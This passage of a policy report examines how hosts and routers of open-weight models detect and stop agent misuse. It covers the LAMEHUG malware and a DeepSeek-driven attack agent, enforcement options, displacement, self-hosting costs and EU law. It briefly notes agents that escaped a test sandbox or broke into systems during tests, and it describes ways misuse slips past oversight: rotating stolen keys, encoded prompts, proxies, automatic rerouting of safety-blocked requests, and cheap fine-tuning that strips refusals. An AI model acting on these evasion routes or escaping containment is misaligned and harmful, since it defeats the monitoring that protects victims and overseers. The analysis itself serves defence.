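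The filters slowed the defenders but didn't affect the intruder, whose models were running inside OpenAI. But this case was unusual. An attacker using a commercial service would have had to get past the same filters, and one investigation can't show how many attacks the filters prevent.

Filters can also block legitimate work outside cybersecurity. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* gives the examples of police analysts who review threats, healthcare providers who work with notes on patients in crisis, and moderators who read reports of abuse. It recommends that customers test how often each model refuses their material. If a filter blocks too much of it, customers may move to a host with fewer safeguards.

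The same model can help both investigators and attackers, so a host that blocks nothing would serve both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Blocking everything related to hacking would stop some attackers, but it would also turn away companies in Hugging Face's position.

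Hosts could avoid some of this conflict by loosening their filters for security teams whose identity and work they have verified. They would also need to monitor these accounts closely, because a stolen key would give an attacker the same freedom. But verification takes time that a company under attack may not have. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A smaller company without the hardware for that would have to get a host's approval in advance or use a host with few filters.

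## What hosts do about misuse, and what known attacks show

When a host suspects misuse, it often has to respond before it knows whether the customer is an attacker, a security tester or the victim of a stolen account key. It may also have only a few hours to act. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a host that reviewed its alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent the takeover.

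### From a warning to a closed account

The table lists the measures a host can take against a customer, from mildest to most severe, and then the steps that help investigators and other companies. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | How quickly it works | Effect on an agent that is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the customer | Minutes to send, perhaps days before anyone reads it | None, unless the customer stops the agent |
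| Slow the account down | Seconds | Each step takes longer |
| Block one model | From the next request | The framework can switch to another model on the same account |
| Revoke an account key | From the next request | The agent stops, unless the framework has another key |
| Close the account | From the next request | All the account's keys fail, but the framework can use another account or host |
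| Preserve evidence | At once for new requests, too late for deleted text | None |
| Report to the authorities | Days to months | None, until the authorities act |
| Alert other hosts | Minutes if the hosts have a channel for it, otherwise days or weeks | Other hosts can refuse the agent if it moves to them |

A warning won't stop a determined attacker, but it can help when someone has stolen a key, because it goes to the key's owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes a theft from METR, which evaluates AI models. The attacker used the key for three weeks. METR found the attacker's use hard to distinguish from its own evaluations, so the model provider would probably have struggled too. A message asking METR to confirm the spending might have exposed the theft sooner.

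Slowing an account down is a good option when a host is unsure whether the account is being misused. If the host limited an agent to one request a minute, 1,000 requests would take almost 17 hours. That would give the host time to investigate, and it would harm an innocent customer less than closing the account.

Blocking a single model makes sense if that model is much better at hacking than the others available. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A customer with a router account can change models by editing one line of a request.

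Revoking a key stops an agent only if the attacker has no others, and some attackers have many. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (The DFIR Report, April 2026) described a server on which an attacker had collected passwords and keys from tens of thousands of configuration files. Keys for AI services were the largest category, including those for OpenRouter, Hugging Face and the hosts Groq and Replicate. Attackers also break into gateways, programs that a company installs between its applications and the models it uses. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes target* (2026) explains that one such gateway, LiteLLM, may hold a company's keys for its model providers, so one break-in can give an attacker several keys.

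Anthropic found attackers using stolen keys in ways that would be hard for any host to counter. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. Another group automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had stolen them. Criminals also used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A host with less monitoring than Anthropic would probably take at least as long to notice.

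Hosts can find some stolen keys before anyone complains. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and found more than 6,000 different AI account keys in over 7,000 files. Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that most were accidental leaks with no connection to malware. A host could run the same search for its own keys and revoke any it found, which would protect their owners and disable any malware that depended on those keys.

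Closing an account cuts off all its keys, but the customer may return under a new name, and the attacker keeps whatever the agent has already gained. Anthropic found attackers creating new cloud keys and network backdoors inside victims' systems to keep their access after the victims changed their passwords. One group had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Such jobs may not need a model, in which case they would keep running after the host closed the account.

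A host that closes an account should therefore also try to warn the victim. The agent's requests often contain the addresses of the systems it is attacking, which may be enough to identify their owners. The DFIR Report's researchers used the data on the exposed server in a similar way, and notified all the major victims directly. A host that had deleted the requests could not identify victims from them.

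The same problem affects evidence for investigators. Under US law, a government agency can ask a provider to preserve data for 90 days, as Anthropic explains in its account of government requests. A preservation request alone doesn't require the provider to hand anything over, and it can't recover text that a host has already deleted. A host could start storing a suspicious customer's requests from the moment of an alert, if its contract allowed this.

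Alerting other hosts is the only response in the table that addresses an agent's ability to move between hosts. Anthropic publishes network addresses and domains that attackers have used, which are useful for a while, but attackers can replace an address in minutes. Distinctive prompts may stay useful for longer, because an attacker who rewrites them may have to retest the framework built around them.

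### What companies publish about enforcement

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. It banned 1.45 million in the second half, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Customers filed 52,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about one for every 31 appeals.

These totals are evidence that Anthropic uses its powers on a large scale, but we can learn little from them about agents. They apparently include bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. A person who typed a forbidden question into the chat app counts the same as someone running many agents. The totals also don't show how long customers had misused the service before Anthropic banned them.

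OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for trying to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords and avoiding detection. OpenAI linked the accounts to an operator who managed several at once, and to Russian-speaking criminal groups whose Telegram channels contained evidence of the work. Anthropic has also described many cases, including a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic that it found after a tip from outside researchers. Even a company that monitors its customers therefore relies partly on outside reports.

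Google both develops closed models and hosts open ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how the company disabled accounts and other assets that attackers had used to access its Gemini models. Those models are closed, so these cases don't show how Google treats customers who misuse an open-weight model on its cloud.

The best-documented actions by hosts and routers concern their own security or their suppliers. According to TechTarget, after someone gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's Spaces service in 2024, the company revoked exposed tokens, emailed their owners and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities. OpenRouter removed three hosts in November 2026 because of how they treated customers' data. AI also helped Hugging Face detect the July 2026 intrusion into its own systems, according to Axios' *Hugging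 Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but the company could examine that activity on its own machines.

It is unclear how often Together AI, Fireworks, OpenRouter or AWS suspend customers for misuse. Their contracts and technical documentation describe what action they may take against a customer, but such documents don't normally include enforcement figures. A host could close dozens of abusive accounts a week without announcing it.

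Even hosts that enforce their rules well have reasons not to publicize their enforcement. A small company may have no one to write threat reports. Publishing the details could help attackers avoid detection and make customers wonder how closely the host reads their requests. Successful enforcement is also hard for outsiders to see, since an organization may not know that an agent tried and failed to break into its systems.

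A host could publish useful figures without revealing its methods or any customer's text. It could report how many accounts it closed for hacking, how many of those it found itself, and how long the misuse typically lasted before it closed the account. The last figure would be especially useful for judging oversight of agents, because closing an account after a week does little to stop an attack that takes three hours.

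### LAMEHUG

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used an open-weight model through Hugging Face. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that the team learned on July 10 of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry. The attachment contained the malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and linked, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

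LAMEHUG sent prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct model to get Windows commands. One prompt was for commands to record details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy documents from the user's folders. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. No person approved the commands, but this was a very simple form of autonomous use because the prompts were fixed in advance and the malware didn't return the results to the model for it to choose a next step.

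Hugging Face may not have run the model itself. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, lists the malware's network addresses, which show that Hugging Face's router passed the text requests to a host called Hyperbolic. Some versions also requested a picture from another host, Nebius, as a decoy while the malware worked in the background. Hugging Face was therefore the company that could check the account. It also handled the text in transit, but Hyperbolic processed the prompts.

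Simonovich estimates that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, the secret keys that identify an account. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, thinks the attackers probably stole them. One account can have several tokens, so the figure doesn't establish how many customers were affected.

Stricter identity checks would have done little here if the tokens were stolen. A filter that judged one prompt at a time would also have found little sign of misuse, because system administrators often need commands that list a computer's hardware or copy files. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* also reports that the malware encoded its prompts to avoid detection.

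Hugging Face or Hyperbolic could have noticed the same unusual prompt arriving repeatedly. If the 270 tokens belonged to many different customers, Hugging Face could also have seen unrelated accounts sending identical text. It could have done this by storing only a short fingerprint of each prompt, not the prompt itself. This would have worked on encoded prompts too, as long as the encoding stayed the same. But popular applications also send identical instructions from thousands of accounts, so someone would still have had to look at the prompt to see that it was suspicious.

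Nothing in the published accounts shows that Hugging Face or Hyperbolic noticed the misuse. CERT-UA investigated after receiving information about the emails, and Google had identified the malware in June. Wiz notes that the AI services probably had logs they could have investigated, and that they could have cut the attackers off if the campaign had continued. CERT-UA, Google and Simonovich don't describe any action by either company. The companies may still have revoked the tokens without announcing it, particularly after researchers found the tokens in the malware.

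Google's account of its response to another piece of malware, PROMPTFLUX, is an example of public reporting on enforcement. PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental, used an embedded key to have Gemini rewrite its code and help it evade antivirus software. Google disabled the assets connected with the malware and used what it learned to improve its classifiers and the model. Google discussed both pieces of malware in the same report, but it controlled access only to Gemini, so the lack of any mention of a response by Hugging Face is weak evidence that Hugging Face didn't respond.

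If Hugging Face had revoked the tokens early, it would have disabled the copies of LAMEHUG that depended on them. This would not have recovered documents from computers where the malware had already received its commands, which took only a couple of replies from the model. It probably would not have disrupted the group's ability to steal documents either. Wiz observes that the attackers could have generated the commands in advance and put them in the malware instead of having it query a model, which would have been more reliable.

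### The operator who used DeepSeek

A case from 2026 involved a much more capable agent. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and sent it instructions through Telegram. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) lists the case under July 30.

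The operator tried to break into more than 460 targets, a total that includes both the agent's attempts and manual ones. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code and tried to use it, then chose a different kind of target when that failed. The agent did not break into any of these systems. The operator stole data from three organizations by conventional means and manually ran commands on 11 other systems. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the data theft to the AI-driven attacks, which doesn't match Unit 42's findings.

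DeepSeek's own service supplied the model. The operator's configuration files contained the address of DeepSeek's interface, with no router or outside host in between. The case is therefore evidence about a developer that sells access to its own open-weight models, and doesn't show what Together AI or Fireworks would have done with the same customer.

The operator had a separate coding tool set up to use Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models through Alibaba's cloud. Qwen is Alibaba's own model, but for the others Alibaba would have been a third-party host. Unit 42 found only two sessions with this tool and describes the use as minimal, so Alibaba had little to detect.

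DeepSeek, by contrast, could have found strong evidence of an attack in the requests, which would have included the results of searches for vulnerable systems and the attack code the agent was trying to use. The model's output was also revealing. When its first approach failed, it wrote "Search for larger-scale vulns" and began comparing other products to attack. A monitor that followed the whole session would have had much more evidence than Hugging Face had with LAMEHUG.

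Unit 42 doesn't report that DeepSeek noticed the operation, refused a request or suspended the account. The recovered session ends after the failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek acted later. Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent made a mistake. When asked over Telegram to start a file server, the agent shared the operator's entire home folder, including account keys, target lists and logs of its own activity.

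The targets' settings stopped the agent's attacks. One product could be attacked only if its owner had enabled certain options, and another required a login. If DeepSeek had closed the account during the session, it would have ended an attack that was already failing, and the three organizations would still have lost their data to the manual attacks. Closing the account could have stopped an attack on less well-configured targets, because the agent needed the model to decide each step.

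The evidence on US services is strongest for OpenAI. The company told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After repeated attempts, its systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings. The operator had routed OpenAI's coding tool through a third-party proxy to make the activity harder to trace. A company can therefore sometimes detect misuse even when an intermediary hides the customer, although it isn't clear whether the disabled account belonged to the operator or the proxy.

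The case provides no similar evidence about Anthropic. The operator had also set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but its history contained only ten entries, mostly connection tests and checks of which model was in use. The operator may never have sent a harmful request through Claude Code that would have tested Anthropic's safeguards.

Unit 42 concludes that the US companies' controls probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek as the more permissive option. That fits what OpenAI reported, but someone based in China might also have preferred DeepSeek because it was cheaper or easier to reach. Disabling the OpenAI account could not stop an agent running on DeepSeek's model.

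## How much use passes through hosts, and where a refused customer can go

A host can close only its own customers' accounts, and closing one reduces harm only if the customer doesn't continue somewhere else. Routers and hosts publish counts of the tokens they process, which give a partial idea of how much use they could oversee. There is much less evidence about what refused customers do next.

### Tokens that pass through routers and hosts

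OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, or about 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A year earlier it had processed 7.18 trillion in a week. Miller gives a lower figure for November, roughly 25 trillion a day. Both totals include closed models but exclude requests that customers send directly to a developer or a cloud company, models that customers run on their own hardware, and consumer apps.

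Open-weight models process most of OpenRouter's tokens. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists the ten most-used models in a week in early December, which together processed about 147 trillion tokens. Eight of them come from developers that usually publish their weights, and these processed 88% of those tokens. The other two belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. The open-weight share across the whole platform is probably lower, because the top ten include several very cheap, heavily used open models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put it at 69.1% of the tokens from models that could be classified as open or closed.

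The published totals don't show how much use reached an outside host, because they don't separate out the requests that a router sent to the model's own developer. OpenRouter, for example, sends some requests for Claude to Anthropic.

AI Gateway, a router run by the web-hosting company Vercel, handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, as many as OpenRouter handles in a few days. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of those tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. The July figure counts only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so it leaves out open models from companies such as Alibaba. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the share reached 56% in August, and heise online (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70%.

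Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. In July they accounted for 8.6% of spending through Vercel's router. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Many open-weight tokens come from cheap, high-volume work, such as personal assistants, where a mistake does little damage. Token counts may therefore exaggerate how much serious agent work runs on open models, although this is changing. By the end of July, requests to Kimi K3 on Vercel's router were as long as those to Claude Opus 4.8.

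Specialist hosts add a lot to these totals. Bordeaux's *Fireworks AI* (2026) reports that Fireworks served more than 40 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, 95% of them from models specialized on customers' data. Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) reports that by November, Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion a day from customized models alone. Lambert expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion. The two reports are hard to reconcile, because if customized models still made up 95% of Fireworks' tokens, the total could be as low as 42 trillion. Some of Fireworks' traffic may come through OpenRouter, so adding the two companies' figures could count the same tokens twice.

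Lambert has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down their usage by type of model and calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

### The part that comes from agents

A request that ends in a tool call is a reasonable sign of an agent. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that 22.2% of requests ended this way in April 2026, up from 11.4% six months earlier. Those requests accounted for 58.9% of all tokens, so on average each used about five times as many tokens as a request without a tool call. This is partly because agent frameworks resend the conversation.

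This measure includes some use that isn't autonomous, such as a customer-service chatbot making a tool call to look up an order while a person waits for the answer. It misses the last step of an agent's run, which normally contains no tool call. It also covers closed models as well as open ones.

Multiplying OpenRouter's 30 trillion daily tokens by Tunguz's 69% and Vercel's 59% gives a rough estimate of about 12 trillion tokens a day from agents using open-weight models. The three figures come from different months and two different routers, so the true number could easily be half or twice as large. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, because an attack like the one in the British and American test of Kimi K3 would use at most 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of that total.

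### Use that hosts never handle

To work out what share of open-weight agent use hosts can reach, we would also need to know how much goes to developers' own services and how much runs on customers' hardware. Nobody publishes either figure for open-weight models as a whole.

A router's figures can miss most of the use of a popular developer's models, because developers also sell access directly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, while OpenRouter processed just over one trillion. OpenAI's models were mostly closed, so these figures don't measure open-weight use, but DeepSeek also sells access to its own open-weight models.

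The evidence on self-hosting is indirect. In early December, Qwen4 35B A3B, a model small enough to run on a good desktop computer, processed 501 billion tokens in its first week on OpenRouter. Some customers probably lacked a suitable computer, but others may have preferred not to install anything. Bordeaux reports that most teams building applications don't want to maintain the equipment and software needed to run models themselves.

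Hosts and routers handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, but we don't know whether that is most open-weight use or a minority. They may handle a smaller share of harmful use than of all use, because people planning an attack have more reason than others to avoid a company that could watch them.

### Five places to go

| Alternative | What the customer needs | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
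| A less strict host | A new account and a small change to the agent framework's settings | The new host, or a router that serves both hosts |
| A host in another country | An account and a form of payment it accepts | The new host, under that country's laws |
| Rented processors | More money, and the skill to install the model | The rental company, which usually sees billing and basic technical data |
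| Owned hardware | A large payment in advance, and the same skill | No company that handles the model's text |
| Access stolen from others | Somebody else's account or server | The victim, and any host that serves the victim |

If a refused customer moves to another host, a company can still oversee the agent, and a cooperating host could refuse it again. If the customer instead rents processors and runs the model itself, no one else sees the prompts.

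A few organizations still have some influence over people who run models on their own computers. Popular programs for this, such as Ollama and LM Studio, rely on llama.cpp, whose founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Lee and colleagues argue that control over local use has shifted toward hardware makers, distributors such as Hugging Face and the software's main developers. These organizations can decide which models are easy to download and run, but they cannot see what an agent does with a model afterward, so their influence is a poor substitute for a host's monitoring.

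In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported that attackers had built an agent that uses stolen access to other people's AI models to plan and carry out attacks. The victims pay for the computing, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). If the stolen access belongs to a host's customer, the attack still passes through the host, but under that customer's name.

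### What self-hosting costs

The main expense is memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. AI processors commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need seven. In practice a customer would use a server with eight, which leaves 140 gigabytes for the conversation and other working data.

Rental prices depend on the processor, the supplier and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, an eight-processor server would cost $24 an hour, $576 a day or about $17,000 a month. If a host charged 50 cents per million tokens for the same model, a customer renting the server would have to process 48 million tokens every hour to break even. Few customers have that much steady work, so most have a good reason to use a host.

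An attacker can rent the server just for the duration of the attack. Under the same assumptions, 100 million tokens would cost $50 from a host, while a day on the rented server would cost $576. The difference would deter a teenager experimenting at home but not a criminal group that expects a ransom payment.

The table applies the same assumed rental price to models of different sizes. Except for Kimi K3, it assumes four bits per parameter.

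| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,400 GB | At least 18 processors, so three eight-processor servers | $1,728 a day |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 500 GB | One eight-processor server | $576 a day |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion parameters | 275 GB | At least four processors | $288 a day |
| Qwen4 35B A3B, 35 billion parameters | 17.5 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB | About $3,400 to buy |

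According to Lee and colleagues, a powerful consumer graphics card cost $1,599 when llama.cpp began in 2023 and now costs about $3,399. The rest of the computer would add to that. The owner can then run the model for little more than the cost of electricity, and has no supplier who could close their account.

However, the desktop model is considerably less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models that run on different amounts of hardware, using an index of AI ability. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best for a single processor scored 23 points below. The index covers many kinds of work, so the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller. An attacker who loses access to a leading model may therefore still attack with a desktop one, but probably with less success.

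This advantage for hosts is likely to shrink for any given level of model ability. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months. Attacks that now need a server may later be possible on a desktop, although defenders will also have better tools by then.

Skill is another obstacle. Mozilla and SlashData asked about 1,400 developers what challenges they face with open models. High computing costs were the most common answer (27%), and 23% mentioned the complexity of deploying, hosting or scaling a model. Only 12% reported no major challenges. Most respondents were trying to run reliable products, whereas an attacker can tolerate crashes and slow replies. A coding agent could probably also do much of the installation for someone who didn't know how.

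### How readily customers switch

Customers of a router can change models by editing one line, and Vercel's data show that they often do. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months, and three in five changed at least a quarter. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, models on Vercel's router had a half-life of six weeks.

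These customers were mostly looking for a better or cheaper model, not escaping a refusal. The figures show that customers who want to move can do so easily, but not how many would move after a host told them to stop.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 comes closer to showing what happens when customers lose access. The model was unavailable for three weeks because of export controls and returned on July 1, 2026. Its daily use on Vercel's router soon recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had never used it before. Many former customers may have found a replacement and stayed with it.

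But the figure doesn't measure what proportion of former customers came back. They could all have returned and still been outnumbered by new teams. The suspension also affected everyone at once, including people who had done nothing wrong, whereas a host would close accounts one at a time for misuse.

OpenRouter switches between hosts automatically and also lets customers list other models to try. Any error, including a "moderation flag", can then automatically send the request to the next model on the list, according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*. A request that one company blocks for safety reasons may therefore reach another company seconds later, and the customer may never learn about the block.

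OpenRouter doesn't try another model when the first one refuses in an ordinary reply, because it doesn't treat that reply as an error. It could handle safety blocks the same way and return them to the customer. Some legitimate requests that a filter blocked by mistake would then fail, but customers could still choose another model themselves.

### Estimating the effect of displacement

Displacement is the movement of a refused customer to another host or to self-hosting. A simple formula shows how much it matters:

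reduction = share of harmful use at cooperating hosts × share of that use they detect and stop × share of those stopped who do not resume elsewhere

Suppose that 60% of harmful autonomous use of open-weight models passes through hosts that cooperate on oversight, that these hosts detect and stop half of it, and that 30% of the people they stop give up. Harmful autonomous use would then fall by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. If hosts shared alerts and refused customers whom another host had stopped, the share who give up might rise to 70%, and the reduction would be 21%.

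These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. But the formula helps to compare different improvements.

| Case | At cooperating hosts | Detected and stopped | Do not resume | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| More hosts cooperate | 80% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Hosts detect everything | 60% | 100% | 30% | 18% |
| Hosts share alerts | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% |

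On these assumptions, shared alerts would help more than perfect detection, which no host could achieve. But the 70% figure may be optimistic, because shared alerts work only if the next host cooperates and can recognize the customer under a new name. They don't stop someone who moves to rented processors, their own computer or a stolen account. If 40% of harmful use already takes place outside cooperating hosts, refused customers can presumably find those places too.

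Better detection could drive attackers away from cooperating hosts before anyone refuses them, so the share of attacks passing through those hosts would fall as the detection rate rose. A host might then record fewer attacks each month and believe its oversight was working, while the attacks continued elsewhere.

The formula also leaves out some benefits. If an attacker resumes a week later, it treats the host's action as a complete failure, although the victim may have used that week to fix the weakness. An attacker who moves to a less capable model may fail, and some people may never try because they expect a host to catch them. But the formula gives full credit to a host that stops an agent after it has copied the victim's files, when stopping it achieves very little.

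### Careless users and determined attackers

A single figure for the share who give up also combines determined attackers with careless users. A determined attacker wants to cause harm and expects companies to get in the way. The operator in Unit 42's investigation had several AI services set up, so losing one would have caused little delay. A careless user means no harm but might tell an agent to collect some data overnight, give it more access than it needs, and not notice when it starts guessing passwords on someone else's server.

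A careless user has no reason to look for a more permissive host. If the host pauses the agent and explains why, the user will probably be alarmed and change the instructions. Small obstacles, such as a default limit on failed logins or a request to confirm that the user has permission to test a system, might therefore work well for these users.

Suppose that 80% of careless users give up after a host stops them, but only 10% of determined attackers do. With the other figures from the starting point unchanged, oversight would reduce careless harm by 24% and deliberate harm by 3%. If careless users made up about two-sevenths of the people stopped, the average share giving up would be the same 30% as before. Oversight could therefore have a small total effect and still usefully reduce accidents.

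The reduction in deliberate attacks might be smaller than 3%, because determined attackers can start with a host that doesn't cooperate. If only 20% of their use passed through cooperating hosts, the reduction would be 1%.

The strength of this argument depends on how much harm comes from carelessness, and there are no good figures on that. Security companies report on criminals and spies, while someone whose agent accidentally damages a stranger's system may never find out. In 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. These cases show that agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but both happened during tests of AI models, so they don't show how often ordinary customers' agents behave this way.

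Deliberate attacks may also do more damage on average than accidents, because attackers choose valuable targets and hide the evidence. A host that prevented a hundred minor accidents and missed one theft of medical records would have prevented almost all the incidents but might have prevented less than half of the harm.

Automatic switching also weakens the argument. A careless user won't look for another host, but their router or agent framework may switch them to one. Pausing the user's account at the router would prevent this if it is their only router account, since the pause would apply to every host behind the router.

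### Competition between hosts

Even small obstacles put a host at a disadvantage, because its customers can buy the same model elsewhere. Bordeaux reports that Fireworks' closest competitors, including the hosts Together AI and Baseten, compete on performance, reliability, customization and cost, a list that doesn't include supervision of customers.

The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, while use grew 44-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the latest four-week comparison, use rose by 39% but spending hardly changed, so revenue per token fell by about 28%. That leaves less money to examine each agent's run. Part of the drop in price comes from customers choosing cheaper models, so individual hosts may not have cut their prices by as much.

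If monitoring raised every host's prices by 2%, total use would probably fall modestly, by about 2.4%. This estimate uses the price elasticity of 1.2 that EconoTimes reports for the fourth quarter, meaning that a 1% change in price went with a change of about 1.2% in use. A single host that raised its prices by 2% could lose far more, because OpenRouter takes live prices into account when it chooses a host for each request, so some customers' requests would move to other hosts without the customers choosing to switch.

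Competition on privacy has a similar effect, although customers have good reasons to want privacy. After the Dragos study, a company would be sensible to choose a host that deletes its prompts. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already compete on privacy. A host that kept suspicious conversations for a month would have to persuade customers that its records were safe, while its competitors could promise that they kept no records that could be stolen.

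Hosts can also attract customers, both security teams and attackers, by refusing fewer requests. OpenRouter charges for the model that finally answers a request, so a company whose filter blocks a request loses the sale if another company's model answers it.

These pressures affect some kinds of oversight more than others. Attackers are probably a tiny part of any large host's business, so losing them would cost it almost nothing. The cost comes from honest customers who may leave over false alarms, extra paperwork or reduced privacy. Background monitoring and selective identity checks would limit that loss.

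Large customers may prefer a host that supervises how its service is used. Fireworks' customers include Uber, Samsung and Verizon, which have little reason to object to a ban on hacking and would not want their supplier in the news for helping criminals. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, but most were probably thinking of protecting their own data and might see a host's monitoring as another risk to it.

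The leading hosts can also afford more oversight. Fireworks and Baseten each raised $1.5 billion in the summer of 2026, and Together AI raised $800 million. A small host with thin profits has less money for oversight and less reputation to protect, and it may welcome the customers that larger hosts turn away.

A router could remove some of this disadvantage by requiring every host it uses to meet the same minimum standard. OpenRouter has shown that it will drop hosts over how they handle customers' data. It could also drop hosts that ignore reports of attacks, and stop counting the cost of monitoring against hosts that act on those reports. But routers also compete, and a customer who dislikes one router's rules can switch to another or go directly to a host.

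## What the law requires of hosts and what has been proposed

A host that supervises its customers more closely than its competitors do may lose business. A law that applied to every host could reduce this problem, but most AI law applies to the companies that develop models. Ansari compared European, American and British schemes that use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. None of the schemes places a duty on anyone for running a model.

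If a US company hosts an unmodified open-weight model for customers in the European Union and the United States, its duties depend on how each law classifies it. Several of these laws were written with other kinds of companies in mind.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. A developer that publishes weights for Europeans to download has normally done this already, so a host that later offers the same model probably isn't its provider. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 give a similar example, in which a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider.

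The Act also defines distributors, who make AI systems available in the EU, and deployers, who use them in their work. Both definitions concern systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A host that sells a model's replies to other companies for use in their programs is supplying a model, and the customer who builds an agent around it is more likely than the host to be responsible for a system. If the host also offered its own chat app, it would be supplying a system too, and would have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

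A host with a plain endpoint therefore probably has no duties under the Act for an unmodified model. The exception is a model whose developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, as Tencent's license for its Hunyuan models has done. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a system and offers that system in the EU counts as the model's provider.

A host can also become a provider by modifying a model, but only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most customization needs.

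*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications are very cheap. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A host could remove a model's refusals this way and stay far below the threshold. Storing the weights with fewer bits also takes little computation and can change how a model behaves.

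A host that became a provider under the EU AI Act wouldn't necessarily have to supervise its customers. Providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Monitoring customers could help a provider meet these additional duties, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

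The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers doesn't solve the problem for open models either. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks. A host could do some of the monitoring that the developer can't, but the code is for providers.

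### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

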